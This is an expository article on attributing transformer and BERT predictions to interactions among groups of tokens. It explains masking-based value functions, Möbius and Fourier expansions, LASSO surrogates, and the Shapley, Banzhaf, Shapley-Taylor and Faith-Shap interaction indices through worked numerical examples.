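# Attributing a transformer's prediction to interactions among groups of tokens

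## From a transformer's output to a function of token subsets

Interaction attribution explains one output of a machine learning model by scoring groups of input parts, while older attribution methods score each part alone. For a language model, a researcher hides some words of a text, runs the model on the rest, records the output, and repeats this with other words hidden. The researcher then fits a simpler function to these records. Its terms stand for single words, pairs, triples and larger groups, and the size of each term is its group's score. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, place such work alongside two other branches of interpretability research: data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, and mechanistic interpretability, which analyzes the model's internal components.

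### Tokens, attention and logits

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard description, in which each layer adds the outputs of an attention step and a small feed-forward network to a token's vector. Attention moves information between positions. Each vector yields a query, a key and a value, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value passes to the first. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

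After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a learned matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives the probability of each possible next token (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) has the formula). A classifier works the same way but has fewer outputs. For example, after further training on film reviews, BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, needs only one logit for "positive" and one for "negative".

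Attention mixes the tokens' vectors and the later steps are nonlinear, so the effect of one token on a logit depends on which other tokens are present.

### Why a score for each token can mislead

The standard example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave it to a BERT model trained for sentiment, which scored it +0.98, strongly positive. With "never" masked, the score fell to −0.96. In their analysis, "never" and "fails" each lower the score individually, but the pair raises it sharply.

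A method that allows one number per word has to include the pair's effect in the two words' scores. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that, for this same sentence, such methods attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". A reader of those scores would conclude that the model treats "fails" as positive, and would mispredict its output for "Her acting fails to impress".

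Many outputs don't have this problem. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studied an answer that Llama-3-8B gave about the weather in Antarctica, given a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and removing both had nearly the same effect as adding together the effects of removing each one alone, so single scores were enough. Whether groups matter has to be checked for each output, and that requires a precise definition of what to check.

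### The value function

The value function v assigns a number to every subset S of the input's n units. The number v(S) is what the model returns when the input keeps the units in S and masks all the others. Defining v for a given model and text requires choosing how to divide the text into units, how to mask them, and which number to record.

A unit can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole document. Tokens are the obvious choice for a single model, but models split text differently. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models using words because "Elements", for example, is two tokens for Llama-2-7B and one for Qwen3-8B. Coarse units keep n small. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with large units such as sentences, then splits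 only a few of them into phrases or words. Part of the text can also stay fixed. Qin and colleagues mask the words of a multiple-choice question and its options but leave the surrounding template ("Answer:", the option letters) unchanged. From here on, "token" means whatever unit the researcher has chosen.

Masking means removing a token or replacing it with something neutral. With "never" masked, the example becomes "Her acting [MASK] fails to impress". In its text experiments, *SPEX* uses [UNK], the tokenizer's symbol for an unknown word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the token's vector with a baseline vector meant to carry no information. All of these methods produce inputs that no one would write, which can distort the scores.

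For a classifier, the function's value can be the logit of the class of interest. For a model that predicts the next token, Lou and colleagues use the log-odds of the token in question, log(p/(1−p)), where p is its probability. For a longer answer, the usual choice is the log-perplexity, which is minus the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The answer is always the one the model produced from the unmasked input, and the model only assigns it a new probability for each masked input. Some commercial models return text but no probabilities. For these, Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the model write a new answer for each masked input and measure its similarity to the original, for instance by comparing vector representations of the two texts. In their tests, some of these text-only measures led to explanations close to those from log-probabilities.

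Cohen-Wang and colleagues prefer log-odds to probabilities because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of scores can fall outside that range. The choice of scale also affects what counts as an interaction. Suppose that two tokens each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0, and have no joint effect on that scale. The probability then rises from 0.50 with neither token to 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. The second token adds far less probability than the first, so an analysis of probabilities would report a sizeable negative interaction between tokens that are additive in log-odds.

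Once these choices are made, v is a finite table with one entry per subset of tokens. Each token is either kept or masked, so n tokens have 2ⁿ subsets, and computing each entry takes one forward pass (one run of the model). The six words of the example have 64 subsets, twenty words have about a million, and a 300-word review has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Two ways to expand the table

The value function gives the model's output for each subset of tokens. An expansion rewrites these values as a sum of terms, one for each group of tokens. Two expansions appear in nearly all of the literature.

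The Möbius expansion has a term that counts only if every token of its group is present:

v(S) = sum of I(T) over all groups T contained in S

The number I(T) is the Möbius coefficient of the group T. Other names for it are the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, and the AND interaction. The coefficients come from the table by alternately adding and subtracting:

I(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · v(S) over all S contained in T

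where |T| is the number of tokens in T, also known as the order of the group. For a pair this reduces to v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none), which is what the pair does beyond the two separate effects.

The Fourier expansion uses terms that never vanish and only change sign. A term enters with a plus if S contains an even number of the group's tokens, and with a minus if the number is odd:

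v(S) = sum of (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T) over all groups T

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · sum of (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S) over all subsets S

Here S∩T is the set of tokens in both S and T. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the expansion in this form.

A small example illustrates both. Only "never" and "fails" are tokens, and the other four words are fixed background. The values are round numbers with the same pattern as BERT's: v(none) = 0, v(never) = −1, v(fails) = −1 and v(both) = 1.

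| Group | v, if exactly this group is present | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| never | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| fails | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| never, fails | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

The Möbius coefficient of the pair is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = 3. Its Fourier coefficient is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, because the two single-word values are subtracted. The Fourier coefficient of "never" is (0 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25, and "fails" has the same coefficient by symmetry. The Fourier coefficient of the empty group is the average of the four values, −0.25.

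To rebuild v from the Möbius column, add up whatever is present. "Never" alone gives 0 − 1 = −1, "fails" alone gives the same, and both words together give 0 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 1. The Fourier column needs the signs:

- none: −0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.75 = 0
- never: −0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.75 = −1
- fails: −0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −1
- both: −0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The two columns describe the same function but measure different effects. The Möbius coefficient of a pair uses only the four table entries in which every token outside the pair is masked, so it measures the joint effect of the two words in an otherwise empty text. A Fourier coefficient uses every entry. For a pair, it equals a quarter of the joint effect, averaged over all selections of the remaining tokens. For a single token, it equals minus one half of the average change from adding that token, so a token that raises the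 output on average has a negative coefficient. In the example, adding "never" lowers the output by 1 when "fails" is absent and raises it by 2 when "fails" is present. The average change is an increase of 0.5, so the Fourier coefficient of "never" is −0.25.

Each kind of coefficient can be computed from the other. The Möbius coefficient I(T) equals (−2)^|T| times the sum of the Fourier coefficients F over all groups that contain T, so the pair gets 4 × 0.75 = 3 and "never" gets −2 × (−0.25 + 0.75) = −1. The two kinds react differently to noise. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that random error in the outputs accumulates in a Möbius coefficient, with a variance that doubles for every token in the group. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so independent errors partly cancel. *SPEX* therefore estimates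 Fourier coefficients first and then converts them.

Ren and colleagues also restate the theorem that Möbius coefficients reproduce v exactly on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. Any table of 2ⁿ numbers, even random ones, has such an expansion, because there are as many coefficients as entries. The exact match therefore does not guarantee that interactions are faithful to the model, although Qin and colleagues cite it as a theoretical guarantee of this. The match is informative only when a few coefficients suffice.

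### Surrogates, least squares and the LASSO

In practice no one can fill in the whole table for a long text, so the researcher evaluates v on some subsets and fits a surrogate, a simpler function v̂ that approximates v and serves as the explanation. The simplest surrogate is additive, meaning that it sums a constant and one weight for each token present. Richer surrogates also include terms for groups of tokens.

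Fitting means choosing the coefficients that minimize a loss, a measure of total error. Least squares uses the sum of (v(S) − v̂(S))² over the evaluated subsets as its loss. For the four values in the example, the best additive surrogate by this measure is −0.75, plus 0.5 if "never" is present, plus 0.5 if "fails" is present. Both words get a positive weight, the pattern that *SPEX* reports for single-word methods. Each weight is the average effect of adding that word, taken over the cases with and without the other word. But the surrogate returns −0.75 for a text with neither word, where v is 0, and 0.25 for the text with both, where v is 1.

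Least squares runs into trouble when there are more coefficients than evaluated subsets, because many different surrogates then fit the data perfectly. The LASSO deals with this by adding a penalty:

loss = sum of (v(S) − v̂(S))² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers often choose it by testing candidate values on subsets held back from the fit. Because the penalty on each coefficient is proportional to its size, the LASSO sets coefficients that improve the fit only a little to exactly zero, and it underestimates the size of the large ones. In the example, with Fourier terms, all four subsets evaluated and λ = 2, each coefficient moves 0.25 towards zero. The three coefficients of −0.25 become zero, and the coefficient for the pair drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

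In the Antarctica case, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted 98 weights from 32 masked inputs, which are too few for plain least squares to determine the weights. The fit works because few sentences matter for any one statement. The researchers count a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of two or more. In both summarization and question answering, the number of relevant sentences was often small even when the context was long.

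The usual grade for a surrogate is its faithfulness, R²:

R² = 1 − [sum of (v(S) − v̂(S))²] / [sum of (v(S) − v̄)²]

where v̄ is the average of v and both sums run over all subsets, or in practice over a fresh random sample of them. *SPEX* uses 10,000 test masks for each text. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always returns the average scores 0, and a worse one goes below 0. The additive surrogate of the example has squared errors of 2.25 in total against a variation of 2.75, so its R² is 0.18. The pair term of the Fourier expansion accounts for the other 0.82.

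Deleting small Möbius terms does not work as well. In the example, a surrogate that keeps only the largest coefficient, the 3 for the pair, returns 3 for the full text, where v is 1, and has an R² of −1.18. A researcher who wants a short list of Möbius terms therefore has to refit them. *Learning to Understand* leaves the average v̄ out of its formula for R², which makes no difference if v averages zero, as the paper generally ensures. In the example, leaving it out would change R² from 0.18 to 0.25.

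### Few interactions, of low order

An arbitrary function of n tokens has 2ⁿ independent coefficients, and no method can recover them all from fewer than 2ⁿ evaluations. Most methods therefore assume that v is sparse, meaning that only a few groups have coefficients far from zero, and that most of these groups contain only a few tokens. Limiting group size alone greatly reduces the number of coefficients. For example, 100 tokens have about 10³⁰ subsets, but only 166,750 of them contain one to three tokens.

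The evidence for sparsity comes mainly from texts short enough to fill in the whole table. Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, chose ten words in each, and computed all 1,024 Möbius coefficients for three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B). On average, between 29 and 51 coefficients reached 5% of the largest. *Learning to Understand* used about 20 input parts, which give about a million coefficients, and a few thousand of these brought R² close to 1 for two BERT models and a medical classifier that is not a neural network. Qin and colleagues closely matched the outputs of newer models using the top 3% to 5% of terms, though their terms also include OR terms, which count if any token of the group is present.

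Ren and colleagues prove that sparsity follows from three conditions: no interactions above a certain order, an average output that rises as more tokens are present, and an average output that does not drop sharply when tokens are masked. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences they tested. The remaining sentences, which the proof does not cover, were also sparse, with 43 to 80 large coefficients on average.

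They also list functions for which sparsity fails, though whether it fails depends on the expansion. If the output depends only on whether the number of tokens present is odd or even, every Möbius coefficient is nonzero and the coefficients grow with order, but the Fourier expansion has a single term. A pure AND of ten tokens has one Möbius coefficient and 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. An OR of ten tokens has 1,023 Möbius terms. A model can therefore be sparse in one expansion and not in another, so a method that assumes sparsity assumes it for a particular expansion.

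How well the low-order assumption holds depends on the task. *SPEX* includes least-squares fits with groups up to a fixed size, averaged over many texts. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, R² is 0.84 with single words, 0.96 when pairs are added and 0.99 with triples. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the units are 8 to 15 sentences. For these, R² is only 0.38 with single sentences, 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and still only 0.84 with groups of four.

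## How a score for a group of tokens is defined

The Möbius coefficient of a pair measures its joint effect with every other token masked, while the Fourier coefficient averages that effect over all selections of the other tokens. Other averages give different scores for the same pair in the same model. Most scores come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work together should divide what they earn. Here each token is a player, and v(S) is what the players in S earn without the others.

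### The joint effect in one context

The basic quantity is the discrete derivative. It measures the joint effect of a group T in one context, meaning a set S of other tokens that stay in the text. For a single token i and for a pair i, j it is:

Δ_i v(S) = v(S with i) − v(S)

Δ_ij v(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

For a group of any size:

Δ_T v(S) = sum of (−1)^(|T|−|L|) · v(S ∪ L) over all L contained in T

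The pair's derivative is also the change in i's effect when j is added to the text. A group's Möbius coefficient is its discrete derivative in the empty context, so in the earlier example that derivative is 3 for "never" and "fails".

In a longer text, the derivative varies with the context. "Never" and "fails" might interact strongly when "impress" is present and hardly at all when it is masked. An interaction index combines these values into one number per group.

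### Four axioms settle the single-token case only

For single tokens, the usual index is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Start from the fully masked text, restore the tokens one by one in random order, and record how much the output changes when token i arrives. The average change over all orders is the token's score. It is the only score for single tokens that satisfies four axioms:

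- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: two tokens that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- Dummy: a token that never changes the output gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all) − v(none), the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked text.

The proof uses the Möbius expansion, which writes any v as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 if every token of some group R is present and 0 otherwise. By linearity, the scores for these simple functions determine the scores for v. For each simple function, tokens outside R get zero by the dummy axiom. Tokens inside R get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares add up to 1 by efficiency, so each token of R gets 1/|R|.

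All four axioms extend to groups. Symmetry gives equal scores to groups that differ only by swapping two equivalent tokens, the dummy axiom gives zero to every group that contains a dummy token, and efficiency applies to the sum over all groups up to a maximum order ℓ. But the axioms no longer determine a unique score. Suppose there are three tokens, ℓ = 2, and v is 1 if all three tokens are present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, every token gets the same score a and every pair the same score b. Efficiency then requires 3a + 3b = 1, which has infinitely many solutions, including a = 1/3 with b = 0 and a = 0 with b = 1/3.

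Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, call the search for a unique Shapley interaction index an open research question. They also restate a theorem that any index satisfying the first three axioms is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the group and the context. The proposed indices differ in their weights.

### The main indices

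Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined two of the indices in 1999. The Shapley interaction index is

sum of [|S|! · (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |T| + 1)!] · Δ_T v(S) over all S outside T

For a single token, this index is the Shapley value. Its extra condition, the recursive axiom, derives the scores of larger groups from those of smaller ones. For a pair of tokens i and j, the score must equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always masked. With this condition, the index does not satisfy efficiency for groups, because the single-token scores already add up to v(all) − v(none) and any pair scores are added to that total.

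The Banzhaf interaction index is the plain average of the derivatives over all contexts:

(1 / 2^(n−|T|)) · sum of Δ_T v(S) over all S outside T

It also satisfies the recursive axiom, but it lacks efficiency even for single tokens. It instead satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if two tokens are merged into one unit, the unit's score is the sum of their two scores. This is convenient for text, because a word gets the same total whether it is treated as two tokens or as one. The Shapley value does not have this property. In the three-token example, each token has a Shapley value of 1/3, but two of them merged into one unit get 1/2 rather than 2/3.

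Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep efficiency and drop the recursive axiom. They add an axiom called interaction distribution. If the output depends only on whether a whole group R is present, then smaller groups inside R get zero, unless they have the maximum order ℓ. Together with the other four axioms, this determines the index:

- for |T| < ℓ: Δ_T v(none), the Möbius coefficient
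- for |T| = ℓ: (ℓ/n) · sum of Δ_T v(S) / C(n−1, |S|) over all S outside T

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Like the Shapley value, the score of a group of maximum order is an average over random orderings of the tokens. The quantity averaged is the group's derivative in the context of the tokens that precede all of its members. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that efficiency holds for each ordering separately, so any other probability distribution over orderings would preserve it. With a fixed left-to-right ordering, for instance, the last two of the three tokens would get the full score of 1 as a pair. Such a choice generally breaks symmetry.

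Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from another property of the Shapley value: it is the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. Faith-Shap keeps the four axioms and requires the scores E(T) to be the coefficients of the best surrogate with groups of up to ℓ tokens. It minimizes

sum of μ(S) · (v(S) − sum of E(T) over all T contained in S)² over all subsets S

with weights μ(S) proportional to (n−1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n−|S|)]. The weights are infinite for the full and the fully masked text, so the surrogate must match both exactly, and this gives efficiency. A later section covers how researchers solve the problem in practice. Faith-Shap satisfies neither the recursive nor the interaction distribution axiom. With equal weights for all subsets, the same fit gives the Faith-Banzhaf index, which has 2-efficiency in place of efficiency.

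*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) makes a fifth proposal, n-Shapley values, where n is the maximum order, not the number of tokens. These keep the Shapley interaction index's scores at the maximum order and correct its lower-order scores so that all the scores together are efficient. With a maximum order of 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values, and at the highest possible order they form a complete decomposition of the output.

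At the maximum order, the formulas all average the same discrete derivatives over different contexts. Suppose that each token outside the group stays in the text with probability x, independently of the others. The Banzhaf interaction index is the average derivative at x = 1/2. The Shapley interaction index weights all x from 0 to 1 equally. For pairs with ℓ = 2, Shapley-Taylor weights x by 2(1−x), which emphasises heavily masked texts, and Faith-Shap weights it by 6x(1−x), which emphasises texts with about half their tokens. Gradient methods such as Integrated Hessians, which a later section covers, replace the discrete derivative with an ordinary second derivative.

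### Three tokens that only work together

In the three-token example, a pair's derivative is 1 if the third token is present and 0 if it is masked, so its average is x when the third token is present with probability x. Averaging x with the weights above gives 1/2 for the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 for Faith-Shap. The table lists all scores for ℓ = 2. Its last three columns add up the scores of all groups present, treating the index as a surrogate. The true outputs for these columns are 0, 0 and 1.

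| Index | Each token | Each pair | Sum of the six scores | One token present | Two present | Three present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 9/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (constant 1/8) | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

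Shapley interaction scores measure different things for single tokens and for pairs. A token's 1/3 is its fair share of the output, while a pair's 1/2 is how much more one token contributes when the other is present. Both are reasonable, but adding them counts the same effect more than once, so the total of 2.5 has no meaning for an output of 1.

The Shapley-Taylor scores correctly show that no single token has an effect on its own. They also give each pair 1/3, although no pair has an effect without the third token. A reader who took the pair scores literally would expect an output of 1/3 when one token is masked.

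Faith-Shap's −1/6 is the hardest to interpret, since no token ever lowers the output. Efficiency sets b = 1/3 − a, so the surrogate returns a for one token and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for two. Both should be 0, and the two sizes have equal weights, so the best fit is a = −1/6, with errors of −1/6 and +1/6. A single-token Faith-Shap score is therefore a coefficient to use together with the pair scores, and a negative score does not show that the token lowers the output.

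The corrected n-Shapley values are also −1/6 and 1/2 here, but this agreement is particular to three tokens. With four tokens that only work together, corrected n-Shapley gives a pair 1/3, while Faith-Shap gives it 3/10.

The simplest description is a score of 1 for the triple, which none of these lists contains. With ℓ = 3, both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the triple a score of 1 and everything else zero. The Shapley interaction index also gives the triple a 1 but leaves the other scores unchanged, which raises the total to 3.5.

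### Reading every index from one surrogate

A researcher does not have to run a separate analysis for each index. All of them are weighted sums of Möbius coefficients I(R), where R runs over the groups that contain T:

- Shapley interaction: sum of I(R) / (|R| − |T| + 1)
- Banzhaf interaction: sum of I(R) / 2^(|R|−|T|)
- Shapley-Taylor: I(T) below the maximum order, and the sum of I(R) / C(|R|, ℓ) at the maximum order
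- Faith-Shap: I(T) + (−1)^(ℓ−|T|) · [|T| / (ℓ+|T|)] · C(ℓ, |T|) · sum of I(R) · C(|R|−1, ℓ) / C(|R|+ℓ−1, ℓ+|T|), where the sum includes only groups R with more than ℓ tokens

In the example, only the triple has a nonzero Möbius coefficient, which is 1. The Faith-Shap formula gives (2/4) · 1 · 1/1 = 1/2 for a pair and −(1/3) · 2 · 1/4 = −1/6 for a token, as in the table.

Fourier coefficients work as well, and for some indices they are simpler. Kang and colleagues derive that the Banzhaf interaction index of T is (−2)^|T| · F(T), so it depends on a single coefficient. (The conversion table in Butler and colleagues prints −2F(T), which is correct only for single tokens.) The Shapley interaction index is

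(−2)^|T| · sum of F(R) / (|R| − |T| + 1)

over the groups R that contain T and whose size is odd or even like that of T. For Faith-Banzhaf, the researcher deletes every Fourier term with more than ℓ tokens and converts the rest to Möbius coefficients. This works because the Fourier terms are uncorrelated over all subsets, so deleting some of them leaves the best fit for the others unchanged.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, compute up to ten indices from one fitted surrogate in this way. They stress that these indices are exact for the surrogate but differ from the language model's wherever the fit is poor. A surrogate that misses an interaction among four tokens will also give the wrong Shapley interaction scores for the pairs inside that group.

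The conversion formulas also show that the indices' pair scores differ only in how they distribute the coefficients of groups of more than two tokens. If v has no interactions among such groups, every index above gives each pair its Möbius coefficient. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) analyses interaction methods in general as rules for this kind of distribution. The choice of index makes little difference for short film reviews, which pairs already describe well, but it can change the explanation considerably for the HotpotQA questions, where larger groups matter more.

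### The dispute over which index is right

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of single-feature methods, that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The same is true for groups, but a user can check whether the consequences of the axioms suit an intended use.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed Shapley-Taylor because the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. If the output is 1 when all n tokens are present and 0 otherwise, the Shapley interaction scores of all pairs add up to n/2, so the total grows with the length of the text while the full text's output stays at 1. The Shapley-Taylor pair scores add up to 1 for any n. Their second example is a majority vote among three tokens, where v = 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction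 index gives every pair zero, because a pair's derivative is +1 with the third token masked and −1 with it present. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each token zero, which fits the intuition that a majority takes at least two. The same objection applies to Faith-Shap, which also gives each pair zero and assigns 1/3 to each token, by the formula above.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also applied their index to a convolutional network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the score. In another review, the opening word "A" had almost no effect alone but interacted strongly with the next word, "crisp", probably because "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review. These findings are plausible, but the paper does not compare them with results from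 other indices on the same sentences.

Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor assigns too much to groups of the maximum order. The score of a smaller group depends only on what that group does in an otherwise empty text. In their example game of 11 players, one player alone earns nothing, and k ≥ 2 players together earn k, less p for every pair among them. Each player contributes about 1, and each pair lowers the total by about p. With p = 0.1 and ℓ = 2, Faith-Shap gives each player 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each player 0 and each pair +0.1, which is the wrong sign for players who reduce each other's earnings. With p = 0.2, all 11 players together earn exactly 0, and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, even though any five or six players earn 3.

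The example is convincing if the goal is to predict outputs for partly masked texts, but less convincing if the goal is to learn what a token does alone, because a player alone in fact earns nothing.

Kang and colleagues measured how well the indices work as surrogates for language models. With pairs as the largest groups, Shapley-Taylor had an R² of 0.72 on film reviews of 8 to 15 words, 0.46 on 16 to 31 words and −0.30 on 32 to 63 words. For the same lengths, Faith-Shap had 0.93, 0.89 and 0.82, and Faith-Banzhaf had 0.96, 0.93 and 0.90. The comparison favours Faith-Banzhaf because R² weights all masked inputs equally, and Faith-Banzhaf minimizes exactly that error. Some of the error also comes from estimating the scores from a sample of masks. Still, the gap between Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap is large, even though both satisfy efficiency.

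Efficiency requires a surrogate to match the model's output exactly on the full and the fully masked text, which can make it fit partly masked texts badly. On HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences, Faith-Shap with pairs had an R² of −19.14, compared with 0.63 for Faith-Banzhaf. Whether this poor fit is acceptable depends on whether the explanation is about the actual text or about the model's behaviour on masked versions of it.

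In *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) object to efficiency for a different reason. They consider scores for single tokens and show that a token's Shapley value equals its effect in the empty context plus a weighted sum of its pairwise derivatives with the other tokens. Negative derivatives, which arise when tokens are redundant or the output saturates, therefore lower the score. In one of their examples, the output is the largest value present among 1, 1, 1 and 4, plus the largest present among 6, 6, 6 and 7. The input worth 7 has a Shapley value of 2.5, and the input worth 4 has 3.25. Chang, Lee and Choi consider this an undervaluation and propose setting all negative derivatives to zero, which gives 7 and 4.

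They report a similar pattern for a BERT model that classified a film review as negative. The top fifth of tokens by Shapley value included only "hardly be" from the phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", while their method highlighted the whole phrase. The results on images were less clear, and KernelSHAP, a standard estimator of Shapley values, sometimes scored better.

The maxima example can also support the Shapley value. Masking the 7 in the full input lowers the output by only 1, because a 6 takes its place, while masking the 4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley ranking correctly reflects these losses, while the new ranking correctly reflects what each input could achieve alone. Chang and colleagues warn that removing negative interactions can misrepresent some variables when a decrease in the output is meaningful, as in regression. Some of the saturation also disappears when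 v is measured in log-odds instead of probabilities.

Group scores can represent redundancy without discarding anything. Suppose v = 1 if at least one of two tokens is present, and 0 otherwise. Each token's Shapley value is 1/2. The method of Chang and colleagues gives each token 1, for a total of 2 when the output is 1. With ℓ = 2, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give each token 1 and the pair −1, so the total equals the output. The negative pair score shows that either token can replace the other.

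## Fitting interactions by weighted least squares and by sampling

The formulas for the indices use all 2ⁿ values of v, so for most texts a researcher has to estimate the scores from a sample of masked inputs. Regression methods fit a surrogate by weighted least squares and take the scores from its coefficients. Sampling methods compute each score directly as a weighted average of the recorded outputs.

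### The Faith-Shap loss

The Faith-Shap scores E(T) of Tsai and colleagues minimize the loss

L = sum of μ(S) · (v(S) − sum of E(T) over all T contained in S with |T| ≤ ℓ)² over all subsets S

The inner sum, which is the surrogate's output, includes a constant E(none) for the empty group.

The weight of a subset of s tokens is proportional to 1/C(n−2, s−1), a shorter form of the expression in the previous section. With 14 tokens, a subset of one token has 924 times the weight of a subset of seven. But there are only 14 subsets of one token and 3,432 subsets of seven, so the one-token subsets together have about 3.8 times the total weight of the seven-token subsets. In general, the total weight of all subsets of size s is proportional to 1/(s(n−s)).

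The axioms leave little freedom in choosing these weights. Tsai and colleagues prove that symmetry holds only if the weight depends on nothing but the size of the subset, and that efficiency holds only if the empty and the full subset have infinite weight. With the dummy axiom added, the weights above are the only ones left. Infinite weights amount to two exact constraints:

E(none) = v(none)

sum of E(T) over all groups = v(all)

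Software often replaces them with a very large finite weight. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) write the loss in this form in *shapiq*, a Python package for computing Shapley interactions.

When all weights are finite, the minimum has an explicit formula. Let p(S) be a column of zeros and ones with one entry per group, which is 1 if S contains the whole group. Then

E = (sum of μ(S) · p(S) · p(S)ᵀ)⁻¹ · (sum of μ(S) · v(S) · p(S))

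The first factor is the inverse of a square matrix with one row and one column per group. It does not depend on the model, so a researcher can reuse it for any text with the same number of tokens. Equal weights give Faith-Banzhaf. For Faith-Shap, the two constraints add Lagrange multipliers to the linear system. The formula with Möbius coefficients from the previous section solves this system exactly.

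In the three-token example, where v is 1 if all three tokens are present and 0 otherwise, the constraints leave only one number to fit when ℓ = 2. If each token has the score a, each pair has the score b = 1/3 − a. The three subsets of one token and the three of two tokens have equal weights, which can be set to 1, so the loss is

L = 3 · (0 − a)² + 3 · (0 − 2a − b)² = 3a² + 3(a + 1/3)²

The derivative of the loss, 12a + 2, is zero at a = −1/6. This gives b = 1/2 and a loss of 1/6, matching the scores in the earlier table. The Shapley-Taylor scores, a = 0 and b = 1/3, also satisfy both constraints, but their loss is 1/3. Faith-Banzhaf, which has no constraints, is off by 1/8 on each of the eight outputs, so its total squared error is 1/8. Faith-Shap matches two outputs exactly and is off by 1/6 on the other six, so its total is 1/6.

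The inner sum can include any chosen set of groups, not just every group up to a fixed size. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends the Faith-Shap regression to such sets and proves that the Shapley values of the single tokens can still be recovered from the fitted scores. In the example, splitting each pair's score equally between its two tokens gives −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3, the Shapley value. Including some pairs in the regression makes the estimates more accurate, so it can be useful even to someone who wants only single-token scores.

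### Fitting the loss to a sample of masks

For longer texts, Tsai and colleagues sample subsets with probabilities proportional to μ(S). They draw a size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n−s)), then a random subset of that size. Because subsets with larger weights are drawn more often, the sampled loss is an unweighted average of squared gaps. The two constraints still apply, and a LASSO penalty on the scores makes it possible to use fewer masks than groups.

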